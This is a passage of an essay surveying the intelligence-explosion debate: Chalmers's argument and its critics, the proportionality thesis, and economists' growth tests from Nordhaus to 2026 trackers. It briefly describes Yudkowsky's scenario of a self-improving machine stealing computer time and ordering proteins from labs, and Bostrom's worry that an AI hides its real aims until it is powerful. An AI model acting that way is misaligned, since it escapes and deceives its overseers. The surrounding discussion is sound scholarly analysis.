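Engine efficiency also had a known limit. A pound of coal contains a fixed amount of energy, and even an engine that wasted none of it would burn about 0.2 pounds to deliver one horsepower for an hour. By the early twentieth century, engineers could therefore improve efficiency at most tenfold. Nobody knows whether machine intelligence has a limit or, if it does, where that limit is.

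### Degrees of transformation

Steam passes some of these tests, partly passes a few and fails others, so a yes-or-no word like "singularity" doesn't describe it well. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer a scale with three levels, meant for discussing AI's effects without first deciding whether machines would reach the human level. All three levels require practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

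| Level | Kind of change | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly affects one area of life, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Affects most important areas of life, usually with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also large enough to shift basic measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

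Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place steam at the middle level, with the other general-purpose technologies. They also consider it for the top level but note that scholars disagree about how much the engine mattered by itself. They think clusters of technologies caused the radical transformations of the past, and that no single technology has clearly caused one. AI might be an exception because it is more like a method for producing many inventions, including language systems and robots, than a single invention.

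The scale lets people disagree about AI's level without disagreeing about whether minds can be superhuman. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could be radically transformative if it automated large parts of scientific research, even if it never matched people at everything. AI could also reach the lowest level through wider use of existing surveillance systems.

The scale's weak point is that a technology's level depends on when it is judged. In 1825 an observer would have seen engines mostly in mines and cotton mills and would have put steam at the lowest level. Steam reached the middle level some decades later, though engines still worked on much the same basic principle. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to allow for this by grading a technology's potential, but potential is hard to observe, and a forecaster can claim for decades that AI has radical potential, whatever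 happens. The scale also has no numerical thresholds. It would be easier to test if, say, the top level required world output to double within ten years.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

In 2025, the comparison between AI and earlier general-purpose technologies became more widely disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would change society as electricity and the internet had. They used "normal" to mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool and that its effects will depend on how fast people adopt it, not that AI is unimportant. They distinguished between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the use of those products. Even if the methods improve quickly, organisations need time to change how they work, and in risky fields such as medicine they have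 good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI's economic effects to take decades.

History offers some support for this. Crafts notes that electricity gave its major boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, and that the delay for steam was about 80 years from Watt's engine. The delay halved from one technology to the next, so AI's might be shorter again, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

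Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, claims that no past transition was a strict singularity. The closest cases he lists include writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, plants, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492), the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He calls such events "phase transitions", meaning fast, disruptive changes that people eventually brought under control with new laws and institutions. He expects most of AI's effects to follow this pattern but thinks there is a small chance of something much more extreme.

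In some of these cases, people suffered greatly before institutions adapted. Steam-driven mills appeared in 1785, but Parliament didn't set up a factory inspectorate until 1833, and according to Bottomley the safety laws still covered mainly textile works until 1867. Even then, the inspectors were too few and too divided to prevent widespread violations. The Columbian Exchange fits the pattern less well, because whether an event looks governable can depend on whose institutions one considers. European states absorbed it, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive, and disease killed a large part of the population of the Americas.

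The list also can't rule out an unprecedented event. None of these events produced machines that could do the work of inventors, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if such machines were built.

The main reply to comparisons with steam and electricity is that earlier machines did not do research. A steam engine could drive a thousand looms but couldn't design a better one, while AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. Vinge had the same difference in mind when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

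The reply needs some qualification, because printed journals, microscopes and computers all sped up research without causing a runaway. Each took over part of the work and left people to do the rest at the usual speed. The part that doesn't speed up limits the pace of the whole, as with Vinge's fast-thinking machines. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much of the work is left for people.

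The causes of past delays also matter. Crafts attributes the long delay for steam to the time it took people to understand the engine's potential when science was primitive. If he is right, machines that could do research would have shortened that delay a great deal. Electricity was delayed because factory owners had to rebuild their factories before electric motors made much difference, and faster research would have helped much less with that. Steam is therefore a worse precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor than electricity is, even though steam's effects took twice as long to appear.

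Makrehchi accepts that research by machines could make AI different. He proposes five signs that would tell a singularity from an ordinary technology:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- AI systems substantially improve their own training, testing or use without human oversight.
- Harm from AI grows faster than audits and other safeguards can limit it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer hold progress back.
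- Labour markets, schools and courts have months to adapt, not years.

Steam showed none of these signs. Its growth was steady, people designed every engine, the supply of affordable coal held it back for decades, and society had generations to adapt. For AI, the self-improvement sign is the most relevant to the dispute, but its condition "without human oversight" is too strict. If people supervised AI systems that did nearly all the research, progress might be just as fast, but the sign would still be absent.

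## Philosophers test the argument for superintelligence, 2010–2024

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it for decades. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rewrote it as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The most important dispute since then has been over an assumption behind the last premise, that a machine more intelligent than its designer is also better at design by at least the same margin.

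### From human-level machines to superintelligence

In Chalmers's terms, "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
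3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three levels. The paper does define them, though its definition of the highest level relies on the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a genius, which nobody has measured.

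Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of motivation. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. He discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that the government wouldn't impose one because it would make a foreign power more likely to build such machines first.

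This condition makes the argument easier to defend but harder to test. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, since that would make the conclusion trivial. But he did count resource shortages, and admitted that it can be unclear whether a shortage stops machines from using an ability or means they never had it. If there were no superintelligence in 2400, a defender could probably attribute its absence to a defeater.

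Chalmers gave two reasons to believe premise 1. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a simulated brain might not understand anything, but Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. The other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own evolution doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve, however rare such planets are. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted that such doubts made the evolutionary argument secondary.

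Premise 1 looks much more plausible now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By 2026 machines outperformed experts at much, though not all, intellectual work. Engineers had built them through machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as another possible route.

The case for premise 2 is that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program.

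The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, replied that progress in machine learning had been neither especially fast nor easy, and that learning algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no adjustment gets them past. But he also wrote that recent advances in recognising speech and images had come largely from bigger neural networks and more data, which suggests that the method could be extended. Premise 2 requires only a modest extension, from the level of an average person to slightly beyond that of the best, and people can make that extension themselves.

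### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is more demanding because it requires machines to keep improving over many generations. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that people build the most intelligent machine they can design, and it is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, the machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that people can design, which is the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor and to every machine after that.

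The table shows what happens if each gain is as large as the last, and what happens if gains shrink. Human intelligence is 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | Each gain is half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
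| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

Chalmers suggested 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. With constant gains, the 49th generation passes it. If each gain is a tenth larger than the one before, the 20th generation does. But if each gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the human level.

In the middle column, intelligence grows without limit, but it would take about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100 times the human level. A critic of premise 3 therefore only has to show that gains shrink fairly quickly, not that intelligence has a limit.

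The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This definition does rule out such a series, but it doesn't guarantee that any machine can build a successor that meets it, so the argument still depends on the proportionality thesis.

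Chalmers supported the thesis mainly with the example of the computer pioneer Alan Turing. He argued that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a gain of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

Thorstad makes two good objections to this. First, it is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that large gains would continue through a hundred generations. Second, using it this way confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. Turing's machines also couldn't design anything, so they didn't provide even one step in the sequence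 that Chalmers needed.

Walsh had a similar complaint, which he considered one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. He argued that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. A neural network that learns to recognise speech doesn't improve its learning algorithm, and people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. When Walsh wrote this, human researchers made all the progress in learning algorithms. AI systems now do some of that research, so ability at tasks and ability to improve AI are no longer so separate, though this doesn't show that they rise in proportion.

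A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that tests the argument well. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers also train other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one. Chalmers thought that the human brain would eventually limit what better teaching could achieve, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. AI differs from teaching in that its designers can change the thing that does the learning, which teachers can't. But the parody has exactly the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish that an explosion would happen.

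### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The numbers in the table depend on the assumption that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured in machines. Psychologists disagree about whether even human intelligence is a single measurable thing. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, notes that a single score doesn't account for creative genius, strategic talent or social skill, let alone the abilities of animals.

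Chalmers replied by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs a self-amplifying capacity, G, meaning that a system with more of G can create systems with proportionately more of it. It also needs a capacity that people care about, H, which rises whenever G rises enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can do the same, then programming ability will keep increasing, and reasoning will increase with it.

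This answers the objection but narrows the conclusion. An explosion in programming ability might not improve the ability to make peace or to be happy. Chalmers agreed that the link was more plausible for science than for happiness, and said it was still an open question how closely such capacities are connected. AI systems have since improved very unevenly, which supports this point.

Thorstad was willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but asked what a claim like "a thousand times more intelligent" means. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, which few people would say happened.

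Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thought that demands for a definition of intelligence were premature. Early scientists could ask why fire is hot without defining fire, because they could point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the wood. If a machine could invent advanced technology and build enormous structures in space, it wouldn't matter much whether anyone called it intelligent.

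Yudkowsky is right that the consequences of such a machine don't depend on the word. But the proportionality thesis requires comparing the size of one gain in intelligence with the size of the next, which people can't do by pointing. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to scales that match people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent, but nobody has such a sense for machines beyond the human level.

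### Whether improvements get harder

Hanson argued in 1998 that improvements get harder because people make the easy ones first. Thorstad compares this to fishing out a pond and adds figures from several industries. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly expanding their research, because the same research effort became 18 times less productive.

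Thorstad argues that machines would also face this difficulty, even if they were better researchers than people, because it is a feature of the problem. Once the easy discoveries have been made, only harder ones are left for any researcher.

This is strong evidence that each improvement would take more effort than the last, but the available effort would grow too. Transistor counts continued to rise exponentially for decades because companies hired more researchers. In an intelligence explosion, every improvement would add to the supply of research effort, without the 25 years it takes to train new engineers. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which economists have since tried to measure.

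Yudkowsky offered human evolution as evidence that intelligence doesn't necessarily get much harder to improve. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was extremely oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about machines, because it comes from only one lineage and natural selection works differently from engineering.

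Thorstad also argues that machine performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. For chess and Go, this is less damaging than it seems, because players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether the programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on whether ability is measured by rating or by odds of winning.

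Thorstad is more convincing about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contains a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. If a machine's design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence too, growth is only linear. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so growth is hyperbolic and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

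To support this example, Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had been doubling computer capacity every 18 months. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. History therefore suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

Some of Thorstad's other criticisms of Bostrom have held up less well. Bostrom had suggested that a machine might improve quickly by absorbing a huge library. Thorstad saw no reason to expect superintelligence from this, because humanity already has the Library of Congress, which "has only taken us so far". But no single person has read more than a tiny part of it. Training on enormous amounts of text turned out to be one of the most productive steps in the history of AI, though Thorstad was right that it didn't produce superintelligence by itself.

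Even if improvements stay easy for a while, intelligence may have a ceiling. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh agreed that there was no reason to put the limit near the human level, but saw no more reason to assume it was far above. Walsh also noted that there are problems no ordinary computer can solve, however fast it is. But a machine wouldn't need to solve those problems to be far better than people at everything people do.

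### Minds that have to wait

Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. If machines design computers and take two years to double their speed, the faster machines will need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each new machine was also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would become infinite by then. Chalmers didn't believe the laws of physics would allow this, but he thought both might rise far beyond the human level in a fairly short time.

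Thorstad objects that some of the work won't speed up. Making better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. This limit also applies to Vinge's fast-thinking machines.

Suppose that in Chalmers's example a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, goes on manufacturing that nobody can shorten. Design time still halves with each generation, but every generation takes at least ten weeks. Infinitely many generations therefore no longer fit into four years, and speed and intelligence stay finite at every date. But once design takes almost no time, there are still about five generations a year. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises by about 60 per cent a year and passes 100 times the human level after about 13 years.

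Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. In this example, the bottleneck prevents hyperbolic growth, but the remaining growth would still alarm most people. A bottleneck that took up half of the original process would matter far more.

Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thought this showed that speed alone could produce something close to superintelligence. But the project also employed more than 100,000 other people, many of whom built and ran the huge plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Even if a very fast physicist had finished the calculations in a second, making the plutonium would still have taken years.

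Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show how much delays matter. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because 0.6 per cent of them were released late and the reaction couldn't grow without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

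He thought that self-improving software might have similarly short delays, though he didn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI. A machine could rewrite its own program, or buy or steal time on other computers, long before anyone built a new chip factory. In his scenario, the machine becomes clever enough to design useful proteins and emails the designs to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours.

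Whether this is plausible depends on how far a machine can get with existing hardware. Making better software doesn't require a mine or a factory, but researchers usually have to test a new learning algorithm by training a network with it, and a fast mind would have to wait for those tests too.

### How much the critics deny

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because they discuss different speeds. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. If that means a hundredfold rise in 50 years, intelligence has to grow by slightly less than 10 per cent a year. Thorstad argues against growth that is exponential or faster and continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he considers Bostrom's 18 months as well as Chalmers's decades. His evidence counts heavily against the 18 months but much less against the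 50 years.

He goes too far in saying it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His evidence shows that its defenders haven't proved growth would be fast enough. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that growth would be too slow. He also argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That is reasonable for a claim about growth within months, but people who expect machines to take over AI research may not find a speed-up extraordinary.

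Robin Hanson made the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture was also developing, he argued, so humanity might reach AI++ levels of intelligence without any machines. Chalmers replied that three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

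Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. He thought people might have to "painfully" program much of the improvement themselves. This prediction is useful because it could be proved wrong if machines came to do most of the work of improving AI.

### Whether the subject is respectable

Some critics thought the whole subject unworthy of serious attention. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, compared it to religion. They distinguished three ways of believing in something momentous and unseen. A rationalist relies on proofs or arguments, an empiricist relies on direct perception, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. They claimed that the arguments for a singularity fail and that nobody has observed one approaching, and concluded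 that people who expect one within a century or so must be fideists.

Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue against Chalmers that if human minds can do things no ordinary computer can, ordinary computers can never design a machine that matches them. Chalmers replied that Bringsjord had given little reason to think human minds have such powers. Mice, apes and Einstein might all be ordinary computers in the relevant sense, which would leave plenty of room for something more intelligent than Einstein. And if human brains do rely on some special physical process, engineers might be able to use it too.

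Bringsjord and Bringsjord also argued against a singularity by observing that a bright toddler could converse far better than any machine. That was a fair observation in 2011, but it is no longer true. By their own standard, then, what we observe no longer counts against belief in a singularity as it did.

The larger problem is that their three categories leave little room for ordinary forecasts. Climate scientists can't prove or observe what the climate will be like in 2100, but their projections don't rely on faith. Vinge answered that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and repeated his advice to plan for several scenarios. He didn't mind if some people involved were a little fideistic, since entrepreneurs often are.

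Believers in the singularity who are certain of a date and explain away every failed forecast do resemble believers in prophecy. The charge does not fit Chalmers, who listed the ways his argument could fail and put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

*Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* makes a more specific comparison. Sceptical theists hold that terrible events are no evidence against God, because God may have good reasons that people can't see. Bostrom similarly warned that good behaviour by an AI system may be no evidence that it is safe, because it may be hiding its real aims until it is powerful. The danger in both cases is that no observation could change the believer's mind. But the comparison concerns how dangerous a superintelligence would be, and doesn't affect the argument that one will exist.

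Academics became more willing to discuss the subject after 2010, though they often failed to address one another's arguments. Chalmers's paper drew 26 published commentaries. By his count, about four thought a singularity likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea. Only three of those seven discussed his premises in detail, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 concentrated on the proportionality thesis. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that other topics were more important. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving millions free to think about the environment.

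Eden had helped edit a 2013 book of essays on the singularity, each followed by a critic's rebuttal, and his 2016 review defended the debate as legitimate. He complained that critics often attacked the plots of films. Most serious writers on the subject rejected the idea of a robot uprising and worried that machines would be indifferent to people rather than hate them. At the other extreme, an American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites for expressing concern about AI.

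He also proposed that every careful account of a singularity combines superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. This describes many writers but not Chalmers, whose conclusion mentions only superintelligence and a rough date. Eden then distinguished a singularity of machines from one in which people amplify their own intelligence. He described the first as usually dystopian and the second as usually utopian, and said that confusing them had caused endless trouble. The distinction is useful, but the labels "dystopian" and "utopian" oversimplify it, since Kurzweil was optimistic about machines and Vinge took seriously the worry that amplified humans might be violent.

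### Why some defenders dropped the word

Some people who accepted Good's argument stopped talking about a singularity, largely because of the confusion Eden described. When Muehlhauser and Salamon argued for an intelligence explosion in 2012, they did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that technology follows exponential curves. A reader who thought Kurzweil's charts were worthless could still accept their argument, but might not have considered it if they had called it an argument for the singularity.

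Yudkowsky distinguished an intelligence explosion from a general economic or technological speed-up, which he noted people now often called a "Singularity". His example was a model of Hanson's in which companies run simulated human brains as workers and the world economy doubles within months. That would be a singularity in the growth sense, but none of the workers is smarter than an existing human, and the model doesn't cover whether they could design anyone smarter.

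Yudkowsky wanted researchers to ask how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If it is too little, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which even millions of copies of a mind like von Neumann's accomplish only slightly more than one copy would. If it is just enough to sustain growth, the result is a gradual "combustion", and if it is much more, an explosion.

"Intelligence explosion" is clearer than "singularity", but it still suggests rapid improvement, which Walsh and Thorstad dispute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore also uses the broader term "recursive self-improvement", which covers everything from people doing almost all the work of improving AI to machines doing most of it. Researchers can study that process without first deciding whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

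## Economists' tests and the conditions for runaway growth, 2015–2026

The philosophers' dispute depended on quantities nobody had measured, such as how much one gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. Economists instead asked how runaway growth would show up in ordinary statistics such as productivity and wages, and later what AI research would have to achieve to cause it.

### How cheap computing could speed up growth

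The best-known tests come from the economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, whose paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) had been circulating since 2015. Nordhaus used the word in its growth sense, counting growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

His mechanism depends on how easily businesses can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing gets 1 per cent cheaper compared with labour. If businesses respond by using 1.25 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and their spending on computing rises by about 0.25 per cent. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and their spending falls.

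When the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of all costs as it gets cheaper. Eventually it makes up nearly the whole economy, which then grows about as fast as computing does. When the elasticity is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share as it gets cheaper, and labor limits how fast the economy can grow.

Even in the favourable case, the change starts slowly. Computers made up about 2 per cent of consumer spending in 2000, and their prices were falling by about 10 per cent a year. An elasticity of 1.25 implies that their share would reach 2.6 per cent after a decade, close to what happened. At that share and rate of price decline, computers add only about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth.

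Nordhaus simulated an economy with this elasticity, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation is constant. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but total income grows so fast that wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80.

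### Six tests and their results

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model and compared them with American data, most of which ended around 2014. The last column of the table shows how a later project at Stanford University rates the same tests.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | His result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, with wide disagreement | Ambiguous | Not used |
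| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio was slowly falling | Negative | Not used |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Rising overall, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
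| Official statistics miss a lot of productivity growth | They missed some, but not enough to hide an acceleration | Negative | Not used |

Even the positive results suggested a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. The share was roughly 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to dominate investment. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

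That conclusion is reasonable if the old pace continues, but a singularity is supposed to change that pace. If capital's share started rising by two points a year, it would reach 80 per cent in 20 years. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant accepted that the tests counted against a singularity soon and, based on such economic arguments alone, would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below half. The participant also thought that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a rather opinionated model of technological change.

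### The tests after the investment boom

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests every month and drops the other three, mostly because good, timely data don't exist. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction. The ratio might rise if machines multiplied before they raised output much, but it should eventually fall as each machine produced more and more.

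The lab adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. For each one, it fits a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulates the values that chance alone might produce afterwards. A result above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between 80 and 95 per cent as mild evidence.

On 1 July 2026, two of the 12 measures showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. If the measures were independent and nothing had changed, chance would produce about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones, fewer than observed. But the measures overlap. The simulations also hold each trend flat after 2010, so a trend that continued from before the AI boom can count as strong evidence. The lab describes both of its strong results as continuing historical trends. Growth in output, labour productivity and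 total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital can't explain) was neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Haver Analytics, a data company, found that the fall in labour's share of American business income that many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026. This is compatible with Stanford's strong result for capital's share, because most of the rise in that share came earlier.

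Investment has changed far more than output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. The firms would risk bankruptcy if their profits didn't grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that a boom big enough to justify the spending would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This estimate reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

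Spending on this scale could by itself turn some of Nordhaus's tests positive. A warehouse full of new chips raises both information technology's share of capital and the ratio of capital to output as soon as the owner pays for it, even if the chips never do anything useful.

Labour productivity is only slightly harder to distort. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's note, reports that American output per hour rose by 2.9 per cent in the year to early 2026, but suggests that much of the rise may come from building data centres, which adds a lot to output and needs few workers. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment supplied about 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Before official figures came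 out, the magazine put productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average.

By contrast, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from years of reorganising around AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disagrees. In the boom of 1995–2000, output growth rose to about 5 per cent a year, from a norm of 3. CSIS thinks the recent figures look more like those after the 2009 crisis, when productivity rose because hours of work fell faster than output.

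Total factor productivity is the best of these tests for telling the two accounts apart because it subtracts the contribution of added capital. Spending on chips can't raise it much unless people use them unusually well. The elasticity matters even more for Nordhaus's mechanism, and AI that can do a whole job might raise it well above 1, but the elasticity is one of the hardest quantities to measure.

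### Growth without limit and growth to infinity

Nordhaus's simulation never produces infinite output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, defines two types of singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a definite date.

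Type I can happen if machines take over all the work of producing goods. Suppose machines produce output worth half their value each year, their owners reinvest a fifth of that output, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 5 per cent a year. If technology also improves by 2 per cent a year, machines are twice as productive after 35 years, and the stock grows by 15 per cent a year. It grows by 35 per cent a year after 70 years and by 75 per cent after 105 years. Nordhaus's economy eventually behaves like this, once labour hardly matters.

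Type II can happen if machines take over research. Better technology then speeds up further improvements, and growth can become hyperbolic, like the curves that Roodman and others fitted to long-run history.

The distinction matters because people could observe a Type I singularity for a long time. Even in an economy growing by 75 per cent a year, economists could check a forecast against the next year's figures.

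### One task that machines can't do

Both types become much harder to reach if even one essential task needs people. Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A factory that can make engines for free but still fits brakes by hand can't sell more cars than it can fit with brakes. The cheap task becomes a tiny part of the total cost, and the slow one limits how fast output can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

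Nordhaus used aircraft to illustrate the importance of the last worker. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

The size of the brake depends on how much remains for people to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same idea to AI research and gives a formula for the most that a research group could produce if it had unlimited machine labour:

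ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is what the human staff could produce alone, α is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of L.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0) | Tasks can partly replace one another (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
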